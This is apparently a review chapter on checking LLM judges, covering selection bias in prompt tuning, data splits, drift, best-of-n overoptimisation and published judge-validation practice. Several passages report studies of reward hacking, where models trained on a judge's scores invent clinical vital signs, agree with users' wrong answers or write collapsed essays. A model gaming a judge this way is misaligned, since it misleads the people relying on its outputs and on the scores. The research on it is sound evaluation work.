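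*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) reports an even smaller test, which proves very little. Five experts rated an assistant's answers to 30 questions on four qualities. The researchers drew worked examples for the judge from 20 of the rated answers and tested it on the other ten. The judge's alignment with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where a perfect match on a quality scores 1 and a half-step error scores 0.5.

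Ten answers rated on four qualities make 40 scores, so the gain is a net five half-steps. Even if five independent scores moved closer to the experts' and none moved away, the p-value would be 0.06. The examples may well have helped, but the test is too small to show it. The researchers had also picked Gemini 3.1 Pro from four models using all 30 questions, so both alignment figures are probably slightly high.

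### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the digest team writes 20 prompts that are all equally good, each matching people on 75% of pairs in the long run. The team scores them on the same 50 labelled pairs and keeps the best. Some prompts will do better than 75% by luck, and the winner is likely to be one of them. Its expected score is about:

p + c × √(p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n)

Here p is the true accuracy, n is the number of pairs, r is the correlation between two prompts' errors, and c is the average largest value in a set of random standard normal draws, one per prompt. The value of c is 1.03 for four prompts and 1.87 for 20. If the prompts make independent errors, r is 0 and the best score averages about 86%, even though no prompt's true accuracy is above 75%.

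Prompts for the same model usually make many of the same errors, which reduces the bias. If exactly one of any two prompts is right on 15% of pairs, r is 0.6 and the best score averages 82%.

| Labelled pairs | Best of 20, independent errors | Best of 20, shared errors (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86% | 82% |
| 200 | 81% | 79% |
| 800 | 78% | 77% |

In practice some prompts are better than others, so choosing the top scorer is still worthwhile. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for how much of the winner's lead over the average prompt is real:

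real share = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies, and e is the standard deviation of the noise they don't share. Suppose s is three points and r is again 0.6. With 50 pairs, the winner will appear about 9.1 points better than the average prompt but will really be only 3.4 points better. With 200 pairs, it will appear 6.7 points better and really be 4.7 points better. Using more pairs to select the prompt therefore leads to a better choice and a less inflated score.

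Hu and Tang measured the bias by scoring prompts on 600 held-out items. They used GEPA to improve prompts for sorting questions by type, with only 16 selection items. Scores rose by 38.8 points on the selection items but by only 19.2 on the held-out items. On banking questions, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. With 256 selection items, the two gains differed by at most three points.

The bias matters most when a prompt is already good. When GEPA started from its own best earlier prompts and used 16 selection items, it appeared to gain 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. In a simpler loop, where models rewrote their own instructions, the first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones did. These were classification and mathematics tasks with definite answers. Human preferences are noisier, so the bias could be larger for judges.

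A small selection set doesn't always produce a worse prompt. GEPA's real gains were similar with 16 and 256 items, perhaps because the small set left more budget for trying prompts. But another optimiser, MIPROv2, gained 5.8 points on the question-sorting task with 16 items and 11.4 with 256. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't reliably help in Hu and Tang's own loops, and requiring statistical significance lost most of the available gain on the question-sorting task.

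Selection bias can also make it look as if an optimiser overlooked a better prompt. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best of 5 to 17 saved prompts scored 0.021 higher on the test data than the one the optimiser returned. When the researchers chose the best prompt on one half of the data and scored it on the other, the apparent advantage disappeared (−0.001).

### Three sets of labels

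Someone may read labelled items and write instructions or worked examples to fit them, or use scores on the items to choose between candidate prompts. After either use, the items no longer give a fair estimate of how the chosen prompt will do on new ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this applies even when nobody trains the model, because the bias comes from the researcher's choice of prompt.

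The digest team therefore needs to split its labels into three parts.

| Part | Use | Rough size for the digest team |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Read the judge's mistakes, revise the rubric, take worked examples | 50 to 100 pairs |
| Selection | Compare candidate prompts by score, without reading the items | About 200 pairs |
| Final test | Run the old version and the chosen one, once | About 470 pairs to detect a five-point gain |

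The earlier calculation for comparing two versions gives the size of the final test, assuming that exactly one version is right on 15% of pairs. If the team can't collect that many labels, it should try fewer prompts, which reduces selection bias, and accept that it can detect only a larger gain. A team that writes only one revision doesn't need a selection set.

Hu and Tang found that even a small final test removes the average bias. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused items cut the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm an improvement of a few points.

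The team should assign each weekly batch entirely to one part of the data. Otherwise, the optimiser could learn from one pair that a particular summary is bad, then score well on a pair in another part that contains the same summary. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes an extreme version of this problem, in which a prompt contains the answers to its training questions. Separate test questions reveal the problem because the copied answers don't help with them.

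*From Judge Scores to Evidence*, a tutorial from the evaluation toolkit TruLens, uses all three parts, each with 24 summaries of news articles, and keeps all summaries of an article in the same part. The author used the first part to find the judge's mistakes and write new rubrics. One rubric looked promising but made several measures of agreement worse on the second part. The author settled the wording of another rubric before looking at the third part.

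On the third part, the mean absolute error fell from 0.127 to 0.103 on a 0–1 scale, but kappa for pass/fail decisions fell from 0.83 to 0.66. Kappa fell only because the new version wrongly passed two additional poor summaries. A team that hadn't chosen its main measure in advance could call this change a success or a failure.

### Loss of agreement when the items change

A final test shows how a judge performs on items like those it contains. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied what happens when the items change later. They ran judges on streams of 500 chatbot turns from online shopping conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 5.

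The experiments tested five optimisers, alone and in combination. GEPA and SIMBA revise prompts by analysing earlier attempts, and SIMBA can also add examples. Rubric Synthesis writes 12 alternative rubrics and keeps the best prompt, which may be the current one. The other two search for the most useful set of labelled examples, one by simulated annealing and the other with a statistical model called TPE. Each run retuned the judge after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. In one experiment, the mix of human scores changed abruptly after item 214.

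The table shows four of the 12 set-ups on streams that began with low-scoring turns. Each figure is the median reduction in mean absolute error compared with the original prompt, and a negative figure means the tuned judge did worse.

| Judge and optimiser | Before the change | Just after | After the next retuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, medium Rubric Synthesis | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
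| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA then TPE | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemma 4, medium SIMBA | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| Gemma 4, large TPE | 40% | 40% | 34% | 32% |

Across all the streams, the advantage over the original prompt shrank in all 12 set-ups just after the change. By the end, every set-up was ahead of the original prompt again, though most hadn't regained their earlier lead. No optimiser was best for both judges.

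With Rubric Synthesis in the first row, the tuned judge's error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 on the new turns. Judging by the figures, the original prompt's error fell from about 0.9 to 0.6, so the new turns weren't simply harder. The tuned rubric had probably become too specific to the earlier turns, although Kleinkop and colleagues say their experiments don't prove this.

Retuning the judge whenever its average error over the latest 20 turns reached 0.4, instead of on a fixed schedule, reduced the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 with Rubric Synthesis and from 0.59 to 0.49 with GEPA. This rule can trigger up to 25 retunings in 500 turns, compared with six on the fixed schedule, so the gain may come from more frequent tuning as well as better timing. The researchers tested the rule with only one judge and one type of stream.

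The feedback in these experiments was also much better than a team would normally have, because the system received the average of three human ratings immediately after every turn. A team that could collect 1,500 ratings for 500 items wouldn't need a judge for those items. Real feedback is usually sparse and late, and it may come mostly from dissatisfied users. The study therefore shows that retuning can restore lost agreement, but not how quickly a team with ordinary feedback could do it.

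### When to refresh the reference set

The team can reuse its human labels when it changes the judge, because people's ratings of a summary don't depend on the judge. The ratings do depend on the summaries and on what readers want, so a change in either may require new labels.

| What has changed | What the digest team should do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Rescore the judge on the existing labels |
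| The model that writes the summaries, or the kinds of paper | Label a random sample of the new summaries |
| The rubric or the intended readers | Relabel every item the change could affect |
| The team has used the final test to choose or revise a prompt | Move those items to the tuning set and label a new final test |
| Nothing that the team knows of | Label a few random pairs every week |

The weekly sample is meant to catch changes that nobody has noticed. It should be random, because readers' complaints reveal only some kinds of mistake. If a judge's agreement is normally 80%, the team needs about 140 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 70%. At 20 pairs a week, that takes seven weeks, or longer if pairs from the same week share summaries. A sample of 20 pairs has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the team shouldn't retune after one bad week.

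When the team knows the summaries have changed, it should label a larger batch straight away rather than wait for the weekly samples to show a drop in agreement. It should retune the judge only if agreement has fallen. It should keep the old items that still resemble current summaries and check that the retuned judge hasn't become worse on them.

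## Experiments in selecting or training on a judge's scores

Developers also use a judge's scores to choose which text to publish or to train the model that writes the texts. A judge that agrees well with people on an ordinary sample can still fail in these uses, because choosing the highest-scoring text favours texts that the judge overrates.

Suppose the digest team uses best-of-n selection, generating n drafts of each summary and printing the one the judge scores highest. Suppose also that one draft in a hundred contains an invented finding, and that the judge always ranks such drafts first. Only about 2% of pairs include such a draft, so the fault lowers pairwise agreement by at most two percentage points, which the team would struggle to detect. But the share of printed summaries with an invented finding is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 4% with four drafts, 47% with 64 and 95% with 300.

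Random error does less harm. If quality and the judge's error vary independently between drafts, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer of 64 drafts will score about 3.3 points above average, and its true quality will be about 1.7 points above average. As with the best of 20 prompts, the team would overestimate its gain, but generating more drafts would still improve the one it selects.

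### Agreement within a prompt

To pick the best draft, a judge must rank drafts of the same summary. An overall correlation mixes this ability with the ability to recognise which papers tend to get good summaries. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg separated the two abilities on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100.

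GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, which left a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27. He also calculated how much of the possible gain the judge captured:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

Recovery was 21%, and the judge, GPT-5, picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. The reference was a score stored with the dataset rather than new human votes, so the experiment measures how well GPT-5 reproduced that score.

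Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is therefore:

√(0.74 × 0.81) × between-prompt correlation + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within-prompt correlation

The second term is only 0.06, so nearly all of the 0.47 came from prompts whose answers scored high or low as a group. If GPT-5 had given all four answers to each prompt their average score, its overall correlation would have been about 0.48, but its picks would have been no better than random.

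Including obviously bad answers makes a judge look even better. When Landesberg added one deliberately unhelpful answer per prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart.

He also compared five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
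| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

If scores and quality are normally distributed, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, however many drafts there are. The results in the table fit this rule well, so a team can use the within-prompt correlation to roughly forecast the gain from selection.

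Ties were part of GPT-5's problem. It used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Landesberg therefore had it compare answers directly in a best-of-two test on 7,000 pairs, which cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. However, 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflated recovery. In a stricter best-of-four test with a fixed computing budget, pairwise judging did worse than scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. The digest team should test both formats with the number of drafts it plans to use.

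The drafts would probably all come from one model, which makes them harder to tell apart. Landesberg's pilot of this kind found an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%. The pilot used just 24 prompts and took GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, so the exact figure means little. Still, a team that looked only at the correlation would have expected a much larger gain.

### Overoptimisation

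Selection with a poor judge may improve quality little. With some judges, real quality eventually starts to fall while the judge's scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the classic experiment, which used reward models, judges trained on preference data to score texts. Human labels would have been too expensive at this scale, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then used a small model to pick the highest-scoring of n answers and scored that answer with the large model.

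The large model's score first rose with n and then fell. The gain over a random answer followed this curve:

gain = d × (α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the output away from the original model's, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing from four drafts gains 0.64, choosing from about 150 gains the maximum of 1.00, and choosing from 60,000 gains only 0.66. The researchers proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it still fit the results when they extended the test to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data generally gave better results.

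Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed error would make gains smaller than they appear but could not make quality fall. They attribute falling quality mainly to the selection of texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

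The experiment shows how one model's scores diverge from another's. It doesn't include human labelling errors, which could be a second source of overoptimisation.

Gui, Shao and colleagues have since worked out which kinds of error make quality fall (*Whether or Where?*, 2026). The first three rows of the table assume that the error is independent of quality and that quality has upper and lower limits.

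| Judge's error | Average quality of the pick as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normally distributed | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace, with more large errors | Rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed, with occasional huge errors | Eventually returns to that of a random answer |
| Normal, but larger on poor answers | Can fall below that of a random answer |

In simulations of the last kind, one judge whose picks got worse as n increased still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83. Ordinary agreement figures can miss this problem because they cover all the answers, while selection depends on the few with the highest scores. At n = 64, about half of the picks come from the top 1% of the judge's scores.

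Such failures were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, with 32 answers per prompt. All the clear failures were in code generation. In a separate test with up to 256 answers per mathematics problem, no reward model given the question made clearly worse picks as the pool grew. When the researchers hid the question, one model's accuracy peaked with 4 answers to choose from and was about six percentage points lower with 256. These results are reassuring for moderate selection, but a pool of 32 answers can't reveal a fault that appears once in a thousand.

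The amount of preference data also limits the gain from selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and chose the best n for each, up to 8,192. A 70-billion-parameter model stood in for people. The largest achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and this formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. These models learned to judge almost entirely from the comparisons, so the figures don't apply directly to a prompted judge.

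### Training on a judge's preferences

Training a model on a judge's scores can cause the same problem. Gao and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall under reinforcement learning too. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation in both selection and several kinds of training.

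Qian wanted a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write Chinese essays that sounded less like AI. Qian first tested the judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 16 pairs of texts where the correct choice was known, and it got them all right. The judge then compared 382 pairs of the small model's essays, seeing each pair in both orders. Qian kept the 307 pairs with consistent verdicts and used them for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

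The first version was trained on 89 pairs. The judge preferred its essays to the original model's 83% of the time, counting ties as half, and the repeated passages disappeared. But when Qian trained on 240 pairs, the median essay shrank to 75 characters, although the prompt specified about 300.

The judge had chosen the shorter text in 68% of the consistent pairs. Some of those choices may have been right, since the original essays were often repetitive. But the essays in each pair differed by at most 100 characters, and training extended the preference for shorter text far beyond that range. Even when Qian used only pairs that differed by at most 30 characters, the resulting essays were too short, probably because a conversational style tends to be brief.

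The known-answer checks couldn't have predicted the collapse. Sixteen correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%, and a judge can pass such checks and still favour the shorter of two similar texts. A limit on essay length, set in advance, caught the collapse before anyone had to read the essays.

Qian partly fixed the problem by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the model for assigning high probability to the preferred texts. With a small weight on this term, the judge preferred the new essays 77% of the time. The paper gives their median length as 213 characters in one place and 156 in another, compared with 237 for the original model.

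The experiment used only one judge model, one genre and eight held-out prompts. The same judge supplied both the training labels and the win rates, so a high win rate partly shows that the model had learned the judge's preferences. Qian did not show that people share those preferences. Without human labels, the length collapse is still convincing, but the claim that the successful versions write better essays is not.

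### Where to collect fresh labels

Before training on a judge's scores, a team can try to correct the judge by labelling some outputs and revising the rubric. Teams usually label a random sample of the current model's outputs, which may contain few or none of the texts that the judge overrates, because those texts are rare until training makes them common.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose labelling outputs that training might make common. Their method, envelope sampling, works as follows:

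1. Train a trial copy of the model on the current judge's scores.
2. Draw outputs from the trial copy, and keep each with a probability that is higher for outputs the copy rarely produces.
3. Have experts label the outputs that remain.
4. Revise the judge to fit those labels.
5. Train the original model on the revised judge's scores.

The second step matters when a judge has several faults. The trial copy mostly produces the texts that the judge overrates most, so labels on its typical outputs might fix the fault behind those texts but leave the next one to show up in training.

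The researchers tested the method on a model that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. Another model revised the judge's rubric using just eight labelled notes.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
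| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but the trained model's notes were hardly better than the original model's. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the labels and quality scores in place of physicians, so the experiment doesn't show whether physicians would agree.

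In a second experiment, a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the judge rewarded agreeing with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the judge's scores raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on typical answers, but it was 2.1% after the same number of labels from envelope sampling. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 from the original model.

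This experiment probably exaggerates the advantage, because each label corrected the judge on only one answer. If the researchers had revised a rubric instead, a single label might have corrected the judge on many similar answers. The theory behind the method also assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say a team usually can't verify.

The digest team could use a simpler version of the idea. If it plans to choose from 64 drafts, people should label some of the drafts that the judge ranks first, as well as a random sample. The team should analyse the two groups separately, as it would with labels on disputed pairs.

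### The case for noisy judges

Some developers argue that a judge can be useful even if its individual verdicts are poor. In *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, a post on the blog of the software company TensorZero, Mishler argues that noise averages out when the aim is to find the better of two systems. The condition is easy to state:

gap in judge's averages = true gap + (average error on A − average error on B)

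With enough outputs, the judge will pick the better system unless its errors favour the worse one by more than the true gap.

Mishler tested 25 versions of an AI agent on each of five tasks, with 50 runs per version. A program calculated the true score of each run.

| Task | Correlation on single runs | Correlation on averages | Better version chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.81 | 0.97 | 97% |
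| Wordle | 0.41 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Extracting names from text | 0.08 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Extracting data from confidentiality agreements | 0.28 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.22 | 0.50 | 64% |

The Wordle result supports the argument well, since a judge that was unreliable on single games still ranked most versions correctly. On the last two tasks, averaging helped much less. The versions may have been nearly equal, or the judge may have favoured some of the worse ones. More runs would help only in the first case. These judges also had some help from labels, because the model that wrote them had access to training data.

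*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to improve prompts without any labels. The optimiser keeps a pool of prompts and repeatedly has the judge compare the outputs of two of them. It concentrates on prompts that could still be the best, and occasionally adds a rewritten version of the leading prompt. On 13 of 16 reasoning tasks with known answers, it found the best prompt of the label-free methods compared.

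The optimiser's success depended on the judge. When two prompts led to different answers, Llama 3.3-70B picked the correct one 89% of the time on a task about tracking objects, but only 59% of the time on a geometry task. In a test with 20 fixed prompts, the optimiser's chosen prompt reached about second place on the tracking task. On geometry it stayed between sixth and eighth, while with a perfect judge the optimiser would have found the best prompt by the fourth round. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the judge's accuracy on geometry to 87%, and the optimiser then found better prompts than its main rival.

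The researchers also ran a small human check on open-ended questions, in which ten volunteers compared answers on 20 examples. On average, 87% of the volunteers preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher. This is encouraging, but the examples included only cases where Llama's scores differed. The check also tested the judge that scored the final prompts, which was given a correct answer to each question, rather than the judge that guided the search without those answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method optimises for quality as the judge scores it, so it may favour a style that the judge scores highly.

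### When averaging helps

Averaging over outputs, like averaging reruns, does not remove bias, so a biased comparison becomes more certain. Suppose system A's summaries are truly 0.3 points better than system B's, but the judge adds 0.5 points to B's because they are longer. Suppose also that scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2. A then gets the higher average score about 38% of the time with 20 summaries from each system, and about 1% of the time with 1,000 from each.

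Averaging several judges reduces only the errors that they don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate what this means for best-of-n selection. If the panel's average score has an error variance of v, and its errors have no extreme tails, then the panel overrates its pick by an average of at most:

√(2v × log n)

This leaves out any error that is the same for all the drafts, since it can't affect which draft is chosen. The table gives the limit for 64 drafts when each judge's error has a variance of 1.

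| Panel | Most it overrates its pick, on average |
|---|---|
| One judge | 2.9 points |
| Five judges, unrelated errors | 1.3 points |
| Five judges, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited judges, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.0 points |

Afrin and Shihab also prove that a team can't detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge adds a point for confident wording, the scores are the same as if confident summaries really were a point better. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which panels of reward models reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it.

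The case for using noisy judges is therefore strongest when a team compares a few existing systems that nobody has tuned to the judge. It weakens once the team optimises for the judge's scores, because the size of the bias is no longer fixed. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser concentrates on the cases where the judge and the real task differ, because scores are easiest to raise there. After six rounds of tuning, that project's own judge matched experts' scores exactly on only 28 of 54 code repositories.

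The digest team can test selection directly by asking readers to compare the judge's pick from four drafts with a random draft for the same paper, without saying which is which. About 50 papers is enough to detect a 70% preference for the judge's picks. Readers could then compare the judge's pick from 64 drafts with its pick from four. If they prefer the pick from four, the team should generate fewer drafts, even though the judge scores the pick from 64 higher.

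## How judges are checked in published work and in deployment

Most of the studies described so far are tests of judges. More often, people use a judge only to measure something else, and many never compare it with human ratings.

### How often researchers check

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers presented at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. They analysed 3,334 of these papers, about generating text such as summaries, translations or dialogue. The share that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation at 43%.

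Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 254 (37%) compared it with human raters. Another 179 used both a judge and human raters but reported no comparison. In about three-quarters of these, the judge and the humans rated at least one of the same qualities, so a comparison was probably feasible. The paper's headline figure of under 8% is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which used no judge. The counts are approximate. Annotators who read 90 of the papers agreed with the model 88.9% of the time on whether a paper had made the comparison.

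A single high agreement figure may not cover the quality a team cares about. In 70 papers that people read in full, judges correlated fairly well with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4. This may be partly because modern models rarely write clumsy sentences, and correlations fall when items are similar. Whatever the cause, the digest team couldn't rely on a published figure for overall quality if it wanted to rank summaries by coherence.

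Checks can also miss the setting where the judge is weakest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, two tested only its consistency, and eight did neither. One of the 23 introduced a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared its judgments with people's only in English. Three of the eight papers that did neither check used judges on text in languages with little training data, such as Nepali and Yorùbá, where judges tend to be less reliable. The digest team would make a similar mistake if it checked its judge on computer-science summaries and then used it on medical ones.

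Machine-translation researchers share some of the work of checking metrics through WMT's yearly tests, so a paper can use a metric that others have already compared with human judgments. The results may not carry over to new texts, as Deutsch and colleagues found with tie thresholds. Researchers may also ignore the results when choosing metrics. Yang and colleagues found that 81.5% of translation papers still reported BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases and so penalises valid paraphrases. They attribute such choices largely to habit.

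### What pooled agreement figures hide

Li and colleagues, in their review of 134 healthcare studies, summarise the results for three common measures of agreement between judges and experts.

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

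These medians are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well an unchecked judge would do. At least 98 of the 134 studies contributed to none of them. Some used other measures, and some may not have compared the judge with people. Researchers may also be less likely to publish results that show poor agreement, or may replace a judge that does badly.

The choice of human standard can greatly change how accurate a judge appears. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. The first measure is lenient because when experts split on a pass/fail question, any verdict matches at least one of them.

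A judge's agreement with humans also depends on the material it evaluates. When Claude Opus 4.6 validated medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on ordinary concepts but only 0.24 on altered ones. A team that tested it only on ordinary concepts would not expect it to agree so poorly with humans on altered ones.

Differences between measures are easy to misread. With two equally common labels, 80% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. Li and colleagues use a study that reported 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 to illustrate what happens when one label dominates, but that gap alone is not evidence of dominance. Comparing the median kappa with the median correlation is also misleading, because they come from different sets of studies.

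A review like this can show which practices are common and which failures recur, but not what causes good agreement. For example, panels of several judges tend to have some of the highest agreement rates, which Li and colleagues take as support for combining judges. But the panel with the highest rate was scoring multiple-choice questions, which are probably easier to judge than the counselling replies, where agreement was among the lowest. To find out whether using a panel helped, researchers would need to compare it with single judges on the same items.

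In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether chatbots had replied safely to users with symptoms of psychosis. The judges' kappas with the human labels were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, and their majority vote scored 0.74. The vote did better than the average judge but no better than the best one, though it could still be the safer choice for a team that doesn't know which judge is best.

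### Benchmarks that report a human baseline

Some benchmark developers report both how well people agree with each other and how well the judge agrees with people. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and spreadsheets. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build medical models, checked its grader on the physician-labelled data that OpenAI provides with HealthBench, a test of chatbots' health advice.

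| Study | Measure | Judge and people | People and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement rate | 66% | 71% |
| Huang and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Reese and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| *MeditronFO* | Macro F1 (equal weight to both labels) | 0.698 | 0.672 |

GDPval's five-point gap between the experts and the grader is substantial when measured against chance. If there were no ties, random choice would match an expert half the time, so the experts were 21 points above chance and the grader 16. The grader is still attractive because an expert takes over an hour to make each comparison. OpenAI offers the grader as a cheaper option but recommends expert grading, and doesn't provide automated grades for all 220 public tasks.

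Reese and colleagues' two figures are not quite comparable. The 0.80 is agreement between two people working separately, while the 0.75 is the best judge's agreement with labels the two had settled together. The 448 verdicts also came from 64 replies to only 16 user messages, so they contain less information than 448 independent verdicts would.

The *MeditronFO* result rests on far more data, with two to five physicians labelling each of 29,511 decisions. The grader, Gemma-4-31B, agreed with individual physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other. Yet it scored one model 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark than OpenAI had using GPT-4.1 as grader, 11.6 points higher on the hard section and 6.4 points lower on the consensus section. If each team generated its own answers from the model, that may explain some of the difference. The physicians' labels cover only consensus criteria,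 so they can't show which grader is closer to physicians on the other criteria. The researchers therefore compare models only when the same grader has scored them.

A judge may also favour its own model family. Epoch AI, a research group, found in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work. The finding does not establish why. A model might recognise and favour its own style, or it might overlook mistakes that it also makes when writing.

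EUDAIMONIA's judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored several Claude models, so Huang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. The ranking of the 26 models hardly changed, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.96, and xAI's Grok 4.7 ranked first. This is good evidence against strong favouritism in the final scoring. But Claude Opus 4.6 had also helped select the test questions, by identifying messages that led older chatbots to break the rules, and changing only the final judge would not remove a bias introduced at that stage.

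### Strong and weak checks

Judges usually agree with people more closely when there is a correct answer to compare with. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with known answers to test how well AI agents remember long sequences of actions. Its judge was right on 92.67% of 300 items. If the judge's error rate is the same for right and wrong answers and for every system, the measured differences between systems will be about 15% too small, but the systems will be ranked correctly on average.

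*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that measures behaviours such as sycophancy and sabotage. The researchers finished designing the judge before labelling 40 transcripts by hand, so those labels didn't influence its prompt. They then tested 11 judge models on the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.75 to 0.93 and 0.57 to 0.86 respectively, so the order of the two is uncertain. The researchers had also refined the prompt in response to these two models' mistakes, which may have disadvantaged the other models.

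They measured repeatability separately by having judges score 50 transcripts five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. They also ran a test with known answers, instructing models to show ten unusual behaviours and checking whether Bloom could distinguish them from ordinary models. It succeeded on all but self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

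*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with the norms of research integrity, shows why agreement between judges is not enough. Its two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had a kappa of 0.942 with each other, but only 0.857 and 0.868 with the majority of three human annotators. They differed from each other on 3.7% of responses, and each differed from the human majority on about 9%. If the 3.7% rate also holds for the responses that people labelled, the judges gave the same verdict in more than half of the cases where either one differed from the human majority.

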